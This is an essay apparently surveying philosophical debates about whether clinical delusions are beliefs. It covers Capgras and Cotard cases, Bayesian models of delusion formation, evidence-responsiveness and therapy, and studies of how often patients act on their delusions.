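The psychiatrist G. E. Berrios denies that delusions have any content. Porcher (2015), in *Can Dispositionalism About Belief Vindicate Doxasticism About Delusion?*, quotes his description of them as "empty speech-acts that disguise themselves as beliefs". On this view, a patient who says "I am dead" is not claiming anything, true or false. Berrios's evidence is that such patients cannot coherently discuss the statement or its implications when doctors ask what they mean. Porcher gives other examples that might support Berrios's view. One patient said that his mother changed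 into another person every time she put her glasses on, another that there was a nuclear power station inside his body, and a third that he was in Boston and Paris at once.

If Berrios is right that delusions are empty speech, no fact could count against what the patient said, none of her other beliefs could contradict it, and she would have nothing to act on. We would then not need to explain why delusions resist evidence, seem to conflict with other beliefs or often fail to guide action.

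But many patients can discuss what they mean. LU, the patient who said that she had died, thought that the flu might have killed her. Porcher also quotes the writer Esmé Weijun Wang on her own Cotard delusion. Wang woke her husband, crying with joy, and told him that they and their dog were dead. She thought she was in an afterlife, given a second chance because she had not shown enough compassion when she was alive. She became kinder and decided that it made sense to act as though everything were normal. Someone who draws conclusions from a statement and lives by them must mean something by it.

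A defender of Berrios could reply that Wang wrote this later and may have made her thoughts tidier than they were, or that the theory is meant only for patients who cannot explain themselves. The second reply is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that delusions in general are empty. Persecutory delusions, which are far more common than the Cotard delusion, are usually easy to understand. Even the strangest statements have some meaning. We have to understand a patient's claim to be in Boston and Paris at once to see that it is impossible. Bayne and Pacherie add that "I am dead" is not contradictory for anyone who thinks people continue to exist after death.

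Louis Sass makes a milder proposal, that delusional statements have content but we should not take them literally. The early twentieth-century psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler had a similar impression of patients who said they were dogs but did not bark. Shaun Gallagher speaks of "delusional realities", in which a person's whole sense of what is real and familiar has shifted, along with bodily feeling, emotion and relations with other people. These writers may well be right that a list of beliefs leaves out much of what it is like to have a delusion. But as López-Silva and colleagues point out, a person whose experience has changed may also believe what the experience seems to show, so Sass and Gallagher need not disagree with the doxastic view.

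Jakob Hohwy and Vivek Rajan also start from experience, and compare delusions to perceptual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal, and still look unequal after you measure them. This is a good model for a strange feeling that persists whatever the patient knows. But someone who has measured the lines stops thinking they are unequal, so the comparison doesn't explain why the patient accepts the false appearance.

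### Between belief and imagining

Andy Egan thinks that Currie and his critics disagree because both are partly right. In his view, the features typical of belief need not occur together, so a delusion may resemble a belief in some respects and an imagining in others. He calls such a state a "bimagination". The woman with Capgras asserts that her husband is an impostor, as she would if she believed it, but the thought does not affect most of her other beliefs or much of what she does, as if she were imagining it. Egan therefore does not have to explain away her conviction, as Currie does, or find an excuse for her inaction, as Bortolotti does.

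Noordhof objects that the idea fits these patients so well because Egan designed it to fit them. We cannot use it to predict when a bimagining will mix with a person's beliefs or how it will affect her emotions. If we know only that a man "bimagines" that his wife is an impostor, we cannot say whether he will call the police or treat her as usual. But if we think he believes it and keeps quiet because he fears being sent to hospital, we can at least predict that he will speak more freely once he feels safe.

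Egan can reply that there is plainly a range of possible states between a standard belief and a standard imagining, and that some must fall in the middle. Noordhof accepts that such a range is conceivable, but an unusual set of effects may also come from an ordinary belief in unusual circumstances. In an example he borrows from Amy Kind, a man whose wife has just died hears a noise in the next room and for a moment takes it to be her. We would say that his belief that she is dead has not yet sunk in, not that he only half believes it. Egan's proposal would be stronger if psychologists found the same mixture outside the clinic and could predict when the state would act like a belief and when it would act like an imagining.

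### Half-belief

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that the word "believes" fits some patients only partly, and that it is a mistake to look for a yes or no answer. He does not propose a new mental state to describe them. His argument depends on the dispositional theory that Bayne and Pacherie took from him, which he set out in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000). On this theory, each belief goes with a cluster of dispositions. If you believe that there is beer in your fridge, you are disposed to say so, to go there when you want one, to feel surprised if you find none, and to conclude that you needn't go out to buy any. There is no strict list of the dispositions in a cluster, and no single one is necessary or sufficient for the belief. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* compares believing to having a personality trait, such as extraversion, which a person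 may have to a greater or lesser extent.

Everyone is sometimes in between believing something and not believing it. You once knew an old colleague's surname and will one day have forgotten it completely, but there will probably be no single moment at which the belief disappears. Porcher also reports Schwitzgebel's example of a schoolteacher who defines a prime number as any positive integer divisible only by 1 and itself. By this definition 1 is prime, but she never includes it in her lists of primes and would say it isn't prime if you asked. She is quite confident of one thing in one situation and of something incompatible with it in another, so a probability can't describe her state.

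The table applies this to a woman with Capgras, a composite based on what Schwitzgebel and Porcher report about patients with this delusion.

| Someone who believes that an impostor has replaced her husband would be disposed to... | Kind of disposition | The patient |
|---|---|---|
| say so when asked | Behavioural | Says so, apparently sincerely |
| look for her husband or call the police | Behavioural | Makes little effort to find him |
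| avoid the impostor or make him leave | Behavioural | Goes on living with him |
| feel uneasy when she sees his face | Phenomenal (conscious experience) | Lacks the usual feeling of familiarity |
| worry about what has happened to her husband | Phenomenal | Shows little concern |
| conclude that somebody has taken him | Cognitive | Draws few such conclusions |
| defend the claim or give it up under challenge | Cognitive | Admits that it is implausible but does little to defend or revise it |

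She clearly matches the profile in the first and fourth rows and mostly fails to match it elsewhere. Counting rows does not settle whether she believes her husband is an impostor, since the list could be longer and some dispositions matter more than others. Schwitzgebel argues that once we have the whole list, there is no further fact about whether she "really" believes it. What we should say depends on who is asking. If a doctor wants to know how she will answer at the next interview, we can say that she believes her husband is an impostor. The same words would mislead a social worker who wants to know whether she will throw him out. The man who wanted to take the impostor to the police would match more rows, so it would be more natural to call him a believer.

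Schwitzgebel argues that sincere assertion is not enough for belief, using the example of Juliet. She is certain that all races are equally intelligent and may even have done research that shows it. But she is surprised when a black person says something clever, and her unreflective behaviour suggests that she thinks black people are less intelligent. Schwitzgebel thinks she neither quite believes that the races are equally intelligent nor quite fails to believe it. Belief matters to us because it shapes how people act and react in general, and what they say is only one part of that.

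Noordhof considers a version of the example in which Juliet says that all races are equally beautiful but responds more warmly to white faces. If she says this to keep the good opinion of her liberal friends, she may secretly believe something else. Otherwise, she may believe what she says but have emotional responses that do not match it. We can predict more about what she will do from either description than from the statement that she half believes it. This objection is strong where we can find such a description, but sometimes we may find only a mixture.

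Other critics reject the underlying theory of belief. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind, and a representation is normally either stored or not. When a person's belief doesn't affect what she does, they can say that she has it but did not retrieve it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend this kind of account against Schwitzgebel's argument from in-between cases. If they are right, the woman in the table either has the belief or lacks it, even if nobody can tell which.

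As the last section noted, Bortolotti's main objection is that courts and doctors need a yes or a no. Schwitzgebel replies that these decisions are complicated in many cases of delusion, and that a philosophical theory should not make them look simple. Bortolotti also asks whether a half-belief is a belief with indeterminate content or a state that is partly belief and partly something else, such as imagining. Schwitzgebel could say that it is neither, since in his view the indeterminacy lies in how well the word "believes" fits the person. Bortolotti finds his focus on the effects of a state plausible and close to her own emphasis on what people endorse, but she sees no obvious advantage in his view over a sufficiently undemanding notion of belief. She thinks that delusions generally do guide conduct, and that when they do not, we can usually explain this by flat emotions, depression, conflicting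 attitudes or the patient's surroundings.

Bayne and Hattiangadi's *Belief and its bedfellows* (2013) begins with a similar problem outside the clinic. Bridget insists that her son's constant visitors show how sociable he is, but she becomes uncomfortable when anyone mentions drugs, and much of what she does suggests that she knows he is dealing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Bayne and Hattiangadi with Bortolotti among the philosophers who reply to Schwitzgebel that delusions play the same role as beliefs in explaining and predicting what people do. This is convincing for someone who changes his job to escape his persecutors. It is much less convincing for the woman in the table, because saying that she believes her husband is an impostor would predict what she says and very little else. Schwitzgebel can accept both conclusions, since he claims only that some delusions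 are in between believing and not believing.

### Whether dispositions can rescue the doxastic view

Bayne and Pacherie used Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory of belief to defend the doxastic view, which holds that delusions are beliefs. Porcher argues that this does not work, and that we must choose between the theory and the claim that most delusions are beliefs. He builds on the distinction that *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* draws between excused and missing dispositions.

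When there is no excuse, Bayne and Pacherie say that whether we should ascribe the belief depends on the context. Porcher thinks that this gives them less than they want. He uses Schwitzgebel's example of a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but who is not sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we are interested in how she will do in a quiz on dates, it is convenient to say that she believes it, but we learn nothing about her beyond the dispositions we already knew about. In the same way, it may be convenient to say that a patient believes her delusion, but this would not show that she is a believer, as Schwitzgebel's critics claim.

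Some patients with Capgras seem not to care what has become of the missing person. Bayne and Pacherie reply that emotional dispositions are not essential to belief. Porcher also thinks that this reply makes their task harder, because the remaining dispositions then count for more. If the list has five dispositions and a patient lacks one, she still matches four, but if it has only three, she matches two. Patients with delusions often lack dispositions to act or draw conclusions as well, so they may match a shorter list less well.

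He concludes that we cannot give a plain yes or no answer about whether patients with Capgras or Cotard believe their delusions, because our everyday concept of belief is too vague. This seems right as an argument against Bayne and Pacherie. It does less damage to the doxastic view as a whole, since Bortolotti and Noordhof do not rely on Schwitzgebel's theory. Nor does it mean that all patients are in between believing and not believing. Wang said that she was dead, felt joy about it, drew conclusions from it and changed how she treated people, which would match most of any reasonable list of the dispositions that make up belief.

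### Noordhof's dilemma

*Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* raises a worry, close to Bortolotti's, that Currie, Frankish, Egan and Schwitzgebel protect an idealised notion of belief which many ordinary convictions do not meet. This is a fair criticism of Currie but less fair to Schwitzgebel, who agrees with Bortolotti that rationality is not a strict condition on belief and readily says that healthy people are often in between believing and not believing.

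Noordhof thinks all these rivals face a dilemma. If they identify delusions with a familiar state other than belief, such as imagining or acceptance, the proposal is informative, because we know a good deal about how these states work, but the patients are as puzzling as before. Instead of explaining why a woman who believes her husband is an impostor does not look for her real husband, we have to explain why a woman who only imagines it is so sure. If they describe a hybrid state that fits the patients, we cannot tell what else to expect of someone in that state.

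The dilemma is a serious problem for Currie and Egan. It matters less to Schwitzgebel if he is only describing patients, since he can list their dispositions and leave psychologists to explain them. But then he has no explanation to compete with Bortolotti's, and Noordhof thinks that Bortolotti and other defenders of the doxastic view are ahead for now because they offer one.

He still thinks the weak claim may be true. Some people might have a delusion without believing it, because they are engaged in an imaginative project they take very seriously or cannot dismiss a thought they do not quite accept. Wang is a poor candidate, since she worked out why she was in an afterlife and behaved accordingly. A better candidate is the woman who admits that her story is implausible and goes on living with the man she calls an impostor.

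## How people with delusions respond to evidence

People with delusions usually have an answer to evidence against their delusions. One man claimed his own hand belonged to his doctor. Asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands, he replied that a hand is the end of an arm, so the doctor, who had three arms, must have three hands. A woman convinced that an acquaintance loved her still believed it after he told her on the phone that he could barely remember her. In *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, Flores (2021) cites both cases to show why so many philosophers think delusions do not respond to evidence. If they are right, that is a reason to deny that delusions are beliefs. But a delusion might begin as a response to evidence even if it later resists evidence, so we need to know how delusions form before asking why they last.

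### Three theories of how delusions form

The psychologist Brendan Maher argued in the 1970s that a delusion is a hypothesis that explains a strange experience, and that patients reach it by the same kind of reasoning as everyone else, including scientists. In this one-factor theory, only the experience is abnormal.

Capgras delusion is the best-studied example. A familiar face normally causes a small bodily response, measurable as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Some people who cannot recognise faces still have this response. In 1990 the psychologists Ellis and Young proposed that people with Capgras have the reverse problem, recognising the face but lacking the response. Four later studies confirmed that people with Capgras respond no more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2010) argue in *Abductive inference and delusional belief*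 that patients are not conscious of the missing response. On their account, the search for an explanation is also unconscious, and the first thing a patient notices is the thought that, for example, this woman is not his wife.

Maher's theory has trouble explaining why some people have the same impairment but no delusion. Patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes (the lower middle part of the front of the brain) also lack the extra response to familiar faces, yet they recognise their husbands and wives. Two-factor theorists conclude that a delusion requires both an abnormality that prompts the idea, such as the missing response, and a fault in how the person evaluates the idea. Coltheart and colleagues list seven delusions to which they think the same argument applies. Many people with a paralysed left arm, for example, never say that it belongs to someone else. The argument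 is weaker for the Cotard delusion, because as of 2010 nobody had reported measuring its proposed cause, a general lack of bodily response, in patients with the delusion.

The one-factor theory still has defenders, who say that people with delusions reason within the normal range. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Unimpaired abduction to alien abduction*, warns that defining delusions only by their poor relation to evidence risks begging the question in favour of the two-factor theory. Healthy people also hold on to ideas against the evidence, so doing this does not by itself show that a patient has a further impairment. But one-factor theorists still need to explain the ventromedial patients, perhaps by arguing that their experience is not quite the same as that of people with delusions.

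Prediction-error theorists think a single fault affects both experience and reasoning. When something unexpected happens, the brain registers a mismatch, and we pay attention to the event and revise our expectations. If this signal occurs when nothing important has happened, a trivial event seems significant, and the person may revise beliefs that were correct. In a 2007 study, Corlett, Murray and colleagues taught patients with delusions and healthy volunteers which foods went with allergic reactions, then scanned their brains during further trials that confirmed or contradicted what they had learned. In the volunteers, an area of the right prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to contradictions than to confirmations. In the patients, the two responses did not differ significantly, and the difference was smallest in those with the most severe delusions. This is good evidence that the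 signal is disturbed in people with delusions, though the correlation does not establish that the disturbance causes the delusions.

The theory also blurs the line between perceiving and believing. In *Delusional Inference*, McKay (2012) reports the philosopher Martin Davies's objection that, without that line, we would seem to have to call people deluded whenever they see an optical illusion they know is an illusion. Such theories are meant to replace perception and belief with a single hierarchy, but the review *Hierarchical Bayesian models of delusion* finds that the usual descriptions of this hierarchy are inconsistent.

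### A worked example

Coltheart and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to ask whether it is reasonable for a man with the missing response to conclude that his wife is a stranger. The theorem tells us how far a piece of evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis. For two competing hypotheses, it can be written as:

P(stranger | E) ÷ P(wife | E) = [P(stranger) ÷ P(wife)] × [P(E | stranger) ÷ P(E | wife)]

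E is the missing response to the woman's face. P(stranger) is the man's confidence, before E, that a woman who looks like his wife and claims to be her is a stranger. P(E | stranger) is the probability of a missing response if she is a stranger. The left-hand side gives the odds that she is a stranger once he has taken E into account.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities in a patient. Coltheart and colleagues suppose that the man starts out 1 per cent confident that she is a stranger. The missing response has a probability of 0.999 if she is a stranger and 0.001 if she is his wife, a ratio of 999 to 1. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives 999 to 99, or about 10 to 1 in favour of "stranger". On these figures, the man reaches his delusion by correct reasoning.

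McKay objects that an initial confidence of 1 per cent that the woman is a stranger is far too high, because a man who met his wife once a day would then expect an impostor more than three times a year. McKay tries 0.00027, or one impostor every ten years, which is still generous. The evidence then raises the probability that she is a stranger only to 0.21, and a good reasoner would conclude that she is his wife. With evidence this strong, the man's initial confidence must be at least about one in a thousand before "stranger" becomes the more probable explanation.

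McKay therefore suggests that people with Capgras have a bias towards explanatory adequacy, giving too much weight to how well an idea explains the evidence and too little to how probable it was to begin with. In his model, the bias moves each initial probability slightly towards an even chance.

| | Coltheart and colleagues | McKay, without bias | McKay, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability of "stranger" | 0.01 | 0.00027 | 0.00027 |
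| Probability of the missing response if she is a stranger | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Probability of the missing response if she is his wife | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Movement of initial probabilities towards an even chance | None | None | 2 per cent of the distance |
| Final probability of "stranger" | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

Even a movement of 2 per cent raises the effective starting probability of "stranger" from 0.00027 to about 0.01, almost the figure McKay rejected. A starting probability of one in a million would give nearly the same result. The bias therefore removes most of the difference between an unlikely idea and an almost impossible one, so we might expect someone with the bias to accept many bizarre explanations. Yet people with Capgras often have only one delusion. McKay could reply that few other events in a patient's life fit a bizarre explanation 999 times better than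 an ordinary one.

### Whether the fault lies in adopting the delusion or in keeping it

If Coltheart and colleagues are right, the man makes his mistake later, when he gets new evidence. His friends tell him that the woman is his wife, she wears a ring engraved with his wife's initials, and she remembers things that only his wife could know. Suppose, using figures from their paper, that this evidence has a probability of 0.01 if she is a stranger and 0.90 if she is his wife. A man who thought the odds were 10 to 1 that she was a stranger should now think the probability that she is a stranger is only about 0.10. Coltheart and colleagues conjecture that the ventromedial patients revise their beliefs in roughly this way, so that any suspicion they had soon disappears. People with Capgras ignore the new evidence or explain it away, probably because of damage to the right frontal lobe.

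The man's initial confidence makes a large difference. If he were 99 per cent sure that she was a stranger, the same evidence would leave the probability at about 0.52. He could go on believing it for a while without any error in his calculation, but not for long if the evidence kept coming.

McKay raises further objections. Nobody has shown that ventromedial patients ever suspect their spouses of being impostors. Even if they did, the missing response would already have outweighed the wife's insistence on who she was. The response is still missing when the friends arrive, so it is not clear why their testimony should succeed. Also, if the fault stops people from taking in new evidence, it must begin after the man has responded to the strange evidence from his body but before his family can persuade him that his wife is no impostor. Someone who could not take in new evidence at all would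 not learn of unrelated events either, such as a change of government.

Coltheart and colleagues discuss AR, a woman whose left arm was paralysed after a stroke and who said that the arm was her mother's. During a routine test of her balance system, doctors put ice water in her left ear, which also activates the right side of the brain. She then agreed that the arm was hers, but two hours later the delusion was back. Coltheart and colleagues infer that her ability to revise beliefs was weakened but not destroyed. A man with a similarly weakened ability could accept the result of an election but keep a delusion about his wife because the evidence for it returns whenever he sees her. This might also explain why some delusions come and go. He gives in when his family argues with him, but his missing response to his wife continues after they stop, so the delusion can return.

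This deals with the worry about total rigidity and makes the timing less of a problem, but it gives no reason to think that ventromedial patients ever had the delusion. On McKay's theory they never adopt it, because they lack the bias.

Davies and Egan (2013), in *Delusion: Cognitive Approaches*, also defend the view that the fault lies in keeping the delusion. They admit that the ventromedial patients fit McKay's view better, but point out that some people who recover still feel drawn to the old idea. HS, who had denied that he was paralysed, later knew that he was, but said he sometimes felt that he could get up and had to tell himself "no I can't". We would expect this if the idea naturally seems true to someone in his condition and a healthy ability to evaluate ideas lets him reject it.

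Davies and Egan also think that ordinary people keep their beliefs partly in separate compartments, and that a delusion may persist more easily when this separation fails. If a new idea immediately changed everything else a person thought, they would have no independent beliefs left to test it against.

If McKay is right, a man with Capgras gives too much weight to one piece of evidence, so it would be misleading to say simply that his delusion does not respond to evidence. If Coltheart and colleagues are right, he fails to respond to later evidence, but his delusion began as a reasonable response to earlier evidence. That would be a reason to count it as a belief, since an imagining need not begin this way. Some theorists, such as John Campbell, would reject this argument because they think the delusion comes first and changes the experience.

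### Experiments on how patients reason

In 1988 Huq, Garety and Hemsley tested how much evidence people with delusions want before they decide. The researchers used two hidden jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 yellow, the other with 15 red and 85 yellow. They drew from one jar, and participants could see up to 20 beads before saying which jar the beads came from. Those with delusions asked for fewer beads than the comparison group, and nearly half decided after one.

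Psychologists call this bias "jumping to conclusions", but the experiment does not clearly show bad reasoning. If the jars are equally likely at the start, one red bead makes the mostly red jar 85 per cent probable, and a second makes it 97 per cent. As McKay notes, participants typically had no financial reason to wait, and the task cannot distinguish the bias he proposes from correct reasoning on the first draw, because it gives participants no unequal starting probabilities to neglect. Deciding quickly also does not show that a person would refuse to change their mind.

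Todd Woodward, Steffen Moritz and their colleagues have studied that refusal more directly. They found that people with schizophrenia, and healthy people with similar but milder traits, revise strongly held beliefs less than others do when they meet evidence against them. The bias is not confined to delusional topics. Some of the researchers infer that these people are less able to revise their beliefs, but Flores thinks this is a mistake. They respond normally to supporting evidence, still revise somewhat in the right direction when the evidence is against their beliefs, and revise too much in other tasks. Most people with the bias have no delusions, so if it made people unable to respond to counter-evidence, a great many people without delusions would be unable to respond to evidence against anything they strongly believed.

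Her explanation draws on another finding by the same researchers, that people with schizophrenia tend to rate a wide range of explanations as plausible, including ones most people would dismiss. Someone who finds more explanations plausible has more ways to reconcile counter-evidence with what he already thinks, so it seems less decisive to him. Parrott, in *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities*, similarly proposes that patients with Capgras think more things are possible, given what they know, than other people do. If so, a patient may respond sensibly to evidence given the options he takes seriously, and the fault would lie in which options those are.

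### Flores's argument that patients can respond to evidence

Those who deny that delusions are beliefs and those who, like Bortolotti, loosen the conditions on belief usually agree that delusions do not respond to evidence. Flores disagrees. In her view, people with delusions have the capacity to revise them rationally, but other factors, which she calls masks, often prevent them from using it.

Flores compares a patient's capacity to respond to evidence with a runner's ability to cover ten kilometres in under 40 minutes. The runner has this ability if he would succeed in good conditions, even if he fails when he is tired, injured or unmotivated, and even if he is tired most of the time. Likewise, a patient has the capacity if she would revise her delusion when nothing in her own mind was interfering. Flores means evidence in the outside world, such as a heartbeat or a friend's testimony,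 and not just the patient's strange experiences. Most theorists agree that patients respond to those experiences.

She identifies three kinds of mask. The first is strange experiences that keep returning, as in Capgras. The second is motives, since a patient who gives up a delusion may lose her only explanation for what is happening to her, and must admit that something has gone badly wrong with her mind. The third is biases in reasoning, which take effort to overcome.

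Some of Flores's evidence comes from how patients argue. JK, a woman who said that she was dead, agreed that dead people cannot normally feel their hearts beat, but said that her own case was unique. A man who claimed to have two families, one of them a replacement, said when asked that he would find the story "extremely hard to believe" if somebody else told it to him. These patients understand what the evidence supports, and Flores thinks that the ability to judge a response correctly is closely related to the ability to make it. This is suggestive, but people can often judge a response correctly without being able to make it. A man with a phobia may know that a spider is harmless and still be unable to touch it.

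Patients also avoid evidence, which would be pointless if evidence could not change their minds. Robert Chapman, who recovered from grandiose and paranoid delusions, wrote that he had been afraid to check them against reality in case they were "deflated". Andy Egan suggested to Flores that such patients might instead be avoiding proof that they are insensitive to evidence. She replies that this does not fit what patients report. Chapman's account does not fit Egan's explanation, but Esmé Weijun Wang's is closer to it, since she wrote that she avoided proof of being alive because "it pointed to my insanity".

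Recoveries are stronger evidence. Clinicians asked LU, the woman who said she had died of flu, how she had known that her grandmother was dead. LU said her grandmother's eyes had been closed and she had not been moving. LU agreed that her own moving and talking did not fit this, and became less certain that she was dead. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. Her doubts came straight after the argument, so it very probably caused them, though other things could have contributed to her full recovery. Chapman listed alternative explanations for what he had noticed and asked himself whether he had really seen a thing or only a "sign" of it. Another study found that patients with schizophrenia hold their delusions less firmly at some times of day, especially after contact with other people. Flores thinks these people may be supplying counter-evidence, but they may also just be calming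 or distracting.

### Whether therapy shows that the capacity was there

Flores puts particular weight on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which therapist and patient examine the grounds for a delusion together. She cites a 2018 review by Lincoln and Peters, who conclude that it can reduce how strongly patients hold their delusions and how much they act on them. She concedes that many patients do not improve at all and, citing a 2014 meta-analysis by van der Gaag and colleagues, that most of the effects are small to medium. By the usual convention, such effects are about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. Even at 0.5, the average treated patient does better than only about 69 per cent of the comparison group.

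Flores argues that patients who improve in therapy have assessed evidence correctly, so they have the capacity to do so by then, and that they are unlikely to have acquired it in a few sessions. An average improvement is not enough to show that patients assessed evidence correctly, because therapy also offers company, trust and relief from distress, any of which might weaken a delusion without the patient weighing any evidence. The most useful comparison would be with an equally supportive treatment that never discusses the grounds for the delusion. An average may also combine some patients who improve greatly with others who do not improve at all, and it gives no information about the capacities of those who do not.

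Metacognitive training avoids one of these difficulties. It teaches patients to notice biases such as jumping to conclusions, without challenging the delusion directly. Moritz and colleagues report that it reduces delusions. If patients then doubt a delusion that nobody has argued against, this fits the idea that the training removed a mask, letting them use evidence they already had. But they may still be responding to the attention they receive.

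AR's case makes it harder to accept the other step, that patients do not lose the capacity and then regain it. Her delusion disappeared when doctors put ice water in her ear and returned within two hours. Flores could say that the water briefly removed a mask, but it might instead have briefly restored a capacity that the stroke had taken away. In that case, the capacity can come and go quickly. Antipsychotic drugs raise the same question. Flores thinks they remove a mask by making strange experiences less insistent, but they may also improve the patient's ability to reason about those experiences.

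A mood or a wish can plausibly block a patient's ability to respond to evidence without removing it, as a sprained ankle stops a runner from running fast. Damage to the right frontal lobe may come closer to removing the ability, particularly in a patient who has never doubted the delusion. Flores says that when therapy fails, the likely cause is a mask, meaning something that blocks the ability but leaves it intact. But unless there is separate evidence of a mask, no failure could count against her view. Her argument is convincing for LU and Chapman, who changed their minds after considering reasons, and it undermines the general claim that delusions cannot respond to evidence.

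LU's recovery also counts against the view that she was only imagining she was dead, since people do not usually stop imagining something when the facts contradict it. Gregory Currie could answer that the clinicians helped her notice she had mistaken an imagining for a belief.

In a later paper, *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores argues that belief requires the capacity to respond to evidence. If so, a patient who had truly lost this capacity would not believe the delusion. Flores expects few such patients, and she notes that most defenders of the doxastic view never claimed that every delusion is a belief.

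## Whether people act on their delusions

Some case reports support the argument that delusions are not beliefs because patients do not act on them, and others count against it. A man known as DS developed Capgras delusion after a traffic accident and said that impostors had replaced his parents. He said of his father, "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father, Doctor." *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (Rose, Buckwalter and Turri, 2014) reports that DS did not run away from the supposed impostors, call the police or look for his real parents. Another man was convinced that he had a second head. *A phantom head* (Mind Hacks, 2009) retells a 1984 report in which he thought of removing it with an axe and finally shot at it, injuring himself badly.

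Porcher, in *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping*, collects more cases of people acting on their delusions. Some people with Cotard delusion refuse to eat, wash or move, which makes sense if they think they are dead. A 1991 review of 260 patients who misidentified people, as in Capgras, found physical violence in 18 per cent of cases. The large majority were not violent, but people can act on a delusion in many nonviolent ways.

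The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler thought that patients usually did not act on their delusions. In 1911 he compared patients with schizophrenia to a bookkeeper who keeps two sets of accounts, one for the delusion and one for the everyday world. Writers on delusion now use the term "double bookkeeping" when a person holds a delusion but lives partly as if it were false. Bleuler's self-proclaimed emperor and pope helped manure the fields, and his queen of heaven ironed the other patients' shirts. He wrote that none of the "generals" in his care had ever tried to act according to his rank.

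### How often patients act

Later textbooks mostly repeated Bleuler's impression or ignored the question. Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *Acting on delusions. I*, could find hardly any existing data, so they studied 83 newly admitted patients with delusions at London hospitals. On average the patients were 33 years old and had been ill for about seven years.

Interviewers asked each patient which delusion mattered most to them and whether it had made them do or stop doing anything in the past month. Sixty per cent reported at least one such action and 20 per cent reported three or more. About a third had tried to prevent whatever they feared, and a similar number had stopped meeting friends. Twelve per cent had tried to move or leave home.

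To avoid relying only on patients' own accounts, the researchers also interviewed someone else, usually a close relative, about what 59 of the patients had done in the month before admission. Four clinicians then judged whether this behaviour fitted each patient's delusions. They concluded that 28 of the 59 had probably or definitely acted on their main delusion, and that 77 per cent had acted on some delusion. Philosophers who defend the doxastic view often quote the 77 per cent figure, but it includes doubtful cases. The clinicians were sure in only 17 of the 59 cases that the patient had acted on the main delusion.

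Patients and the people who knew them did not agree about who had acted on a delusion. A woman of 22 who thought people were using occult powers against her said she had done nothing about it. Her parents said she had attacked them and her sister, climbed out of a window to escape, and complained to the police about their use of diabolic powers. A woman of 30 said her neighbours were impostors, and that she had asked them who they really were and looked for another home. Her sister had noticed none of this, but said the woman bought food only in certain shops.

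It is risky to infer from an ordinary-looking life that a delusion has no effect. One man wore a green tie because he thought the IRA was watching him and the colour would protect him. Anyone who didn't know about the delusion would have seen nothing unusual. Another patient said that thoughts entered his mind "from spaces in the air". The clinicians had to class him as not acting on the delusion because they could not think what acting on it would look like.

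Wessely and colleagues suspect that their figures are too low, since relatives must have missed some actions. But the sample may have inflated the figures. Strange behaviour can get people admitted to hospital, so a patient who quietly ignored a delusion at home was less likely to be in the study. The threshold for acting on a delusion was also low. A woman who thinks her food is poisoned and refuses one meal in a month counts as having acted, even if she eats all the others. The study is therefore strong evidence against the claim that delusions generally fail to guide action, but it does not show that they guide action as reliably as ordinary beliefs do.

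Whether patients act on a delusion seems to depend partly on its content. By the clinicians' ratings, patients were more likely to act on persecutory delusions than on others, while those with delusions of guilt or grandeur were less likely to act on any delusion. This fits the contrast between Bleuler's patients and the people who move house to escape spies, since it is much clearer how to respond to a plot against you than to being the emperor.

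Whether people act on their delusions may also depend on their diagnosis. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*, a 2026 review, reports that many people with schizophrenia do not look for proof of their delusions and often do not act on them, unlike people with delusional disorder, an illness in which delusions are the main symptom. This generalisation needs some care, because most of the patients in the London study had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and about half of them had acted on their main delusion.

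### Living in two realities

Studies of behaviour cannot tell us what double bookkeeping is like for the patient. Parnas, Urfer-Parnas and Stephensen argued in *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum* (2020) that it affects many symptoms of psychosis, not only delusions. They then interviewed 25 patients for one to four hours each and published the results in *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder* (Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas, 2023). Of the patients, 24 had schizophrenia and one had a milder related disorder.

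Twenty-four of the 25 patients said they lived in two realities, a shared one and a private one. (The researchers could not get enough information from the other patient.) Eighteen thought the private reality was a deeper or truer layer of the world, to which they had special access. The remaining six described something more like a world inside their heads, which one compared to a film that keeps running during a family dinner. Most could tell the two realities apart. One patient who saw visions and heard voices said she knew that other people could not see or hear them.

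Patients felt best when they could keep the two realities separate, and they did not usually act out their delusions then. In acute episodes they could confuse the two. If this is right, the same person may act on a delusion in one month and ignore it in another. It would also help reconcile the Copenhagen interviews with the London figures, since the London patients had just come into hospital and none of the Copenhagen patients was acutely psychotic.

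The researchers conclude that it is a mistake to ask whether patients think their delusions are real. They compare this to asking someone with toothache whether the pain is real. On their view, the delusion belongs to a reality with different standards, so it does not conflict with what the patient knows about the shared world. We should therefore not expect it to guide what she does there. Similarly, the judge Daniel Schreber wrote in a legal document that he was certain of his delusions, but that they concerned only God and the beyond and could never influence his behaviour in worldly matters.

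This works well for delusions about other dimensions, but less well for a patient of the same research group who said that the CIA had surrounded the hospital in order to kill him, and then strolled out to buy an ice cream. His delusion was about the ordinary world, where the agents could have reached him on his way to the kiosk. Schreber is not a clear case either, because he also described standing at a mirror, stripped to the waist and wearing jewellery, to see his body as a woman's. And some of the patients interviewed seem to have ordinary beliefs about their second reality. One said he thought his voices came from the "astral dimension" because he could not explain them in any other way, which is how people talk about a theory they believe.

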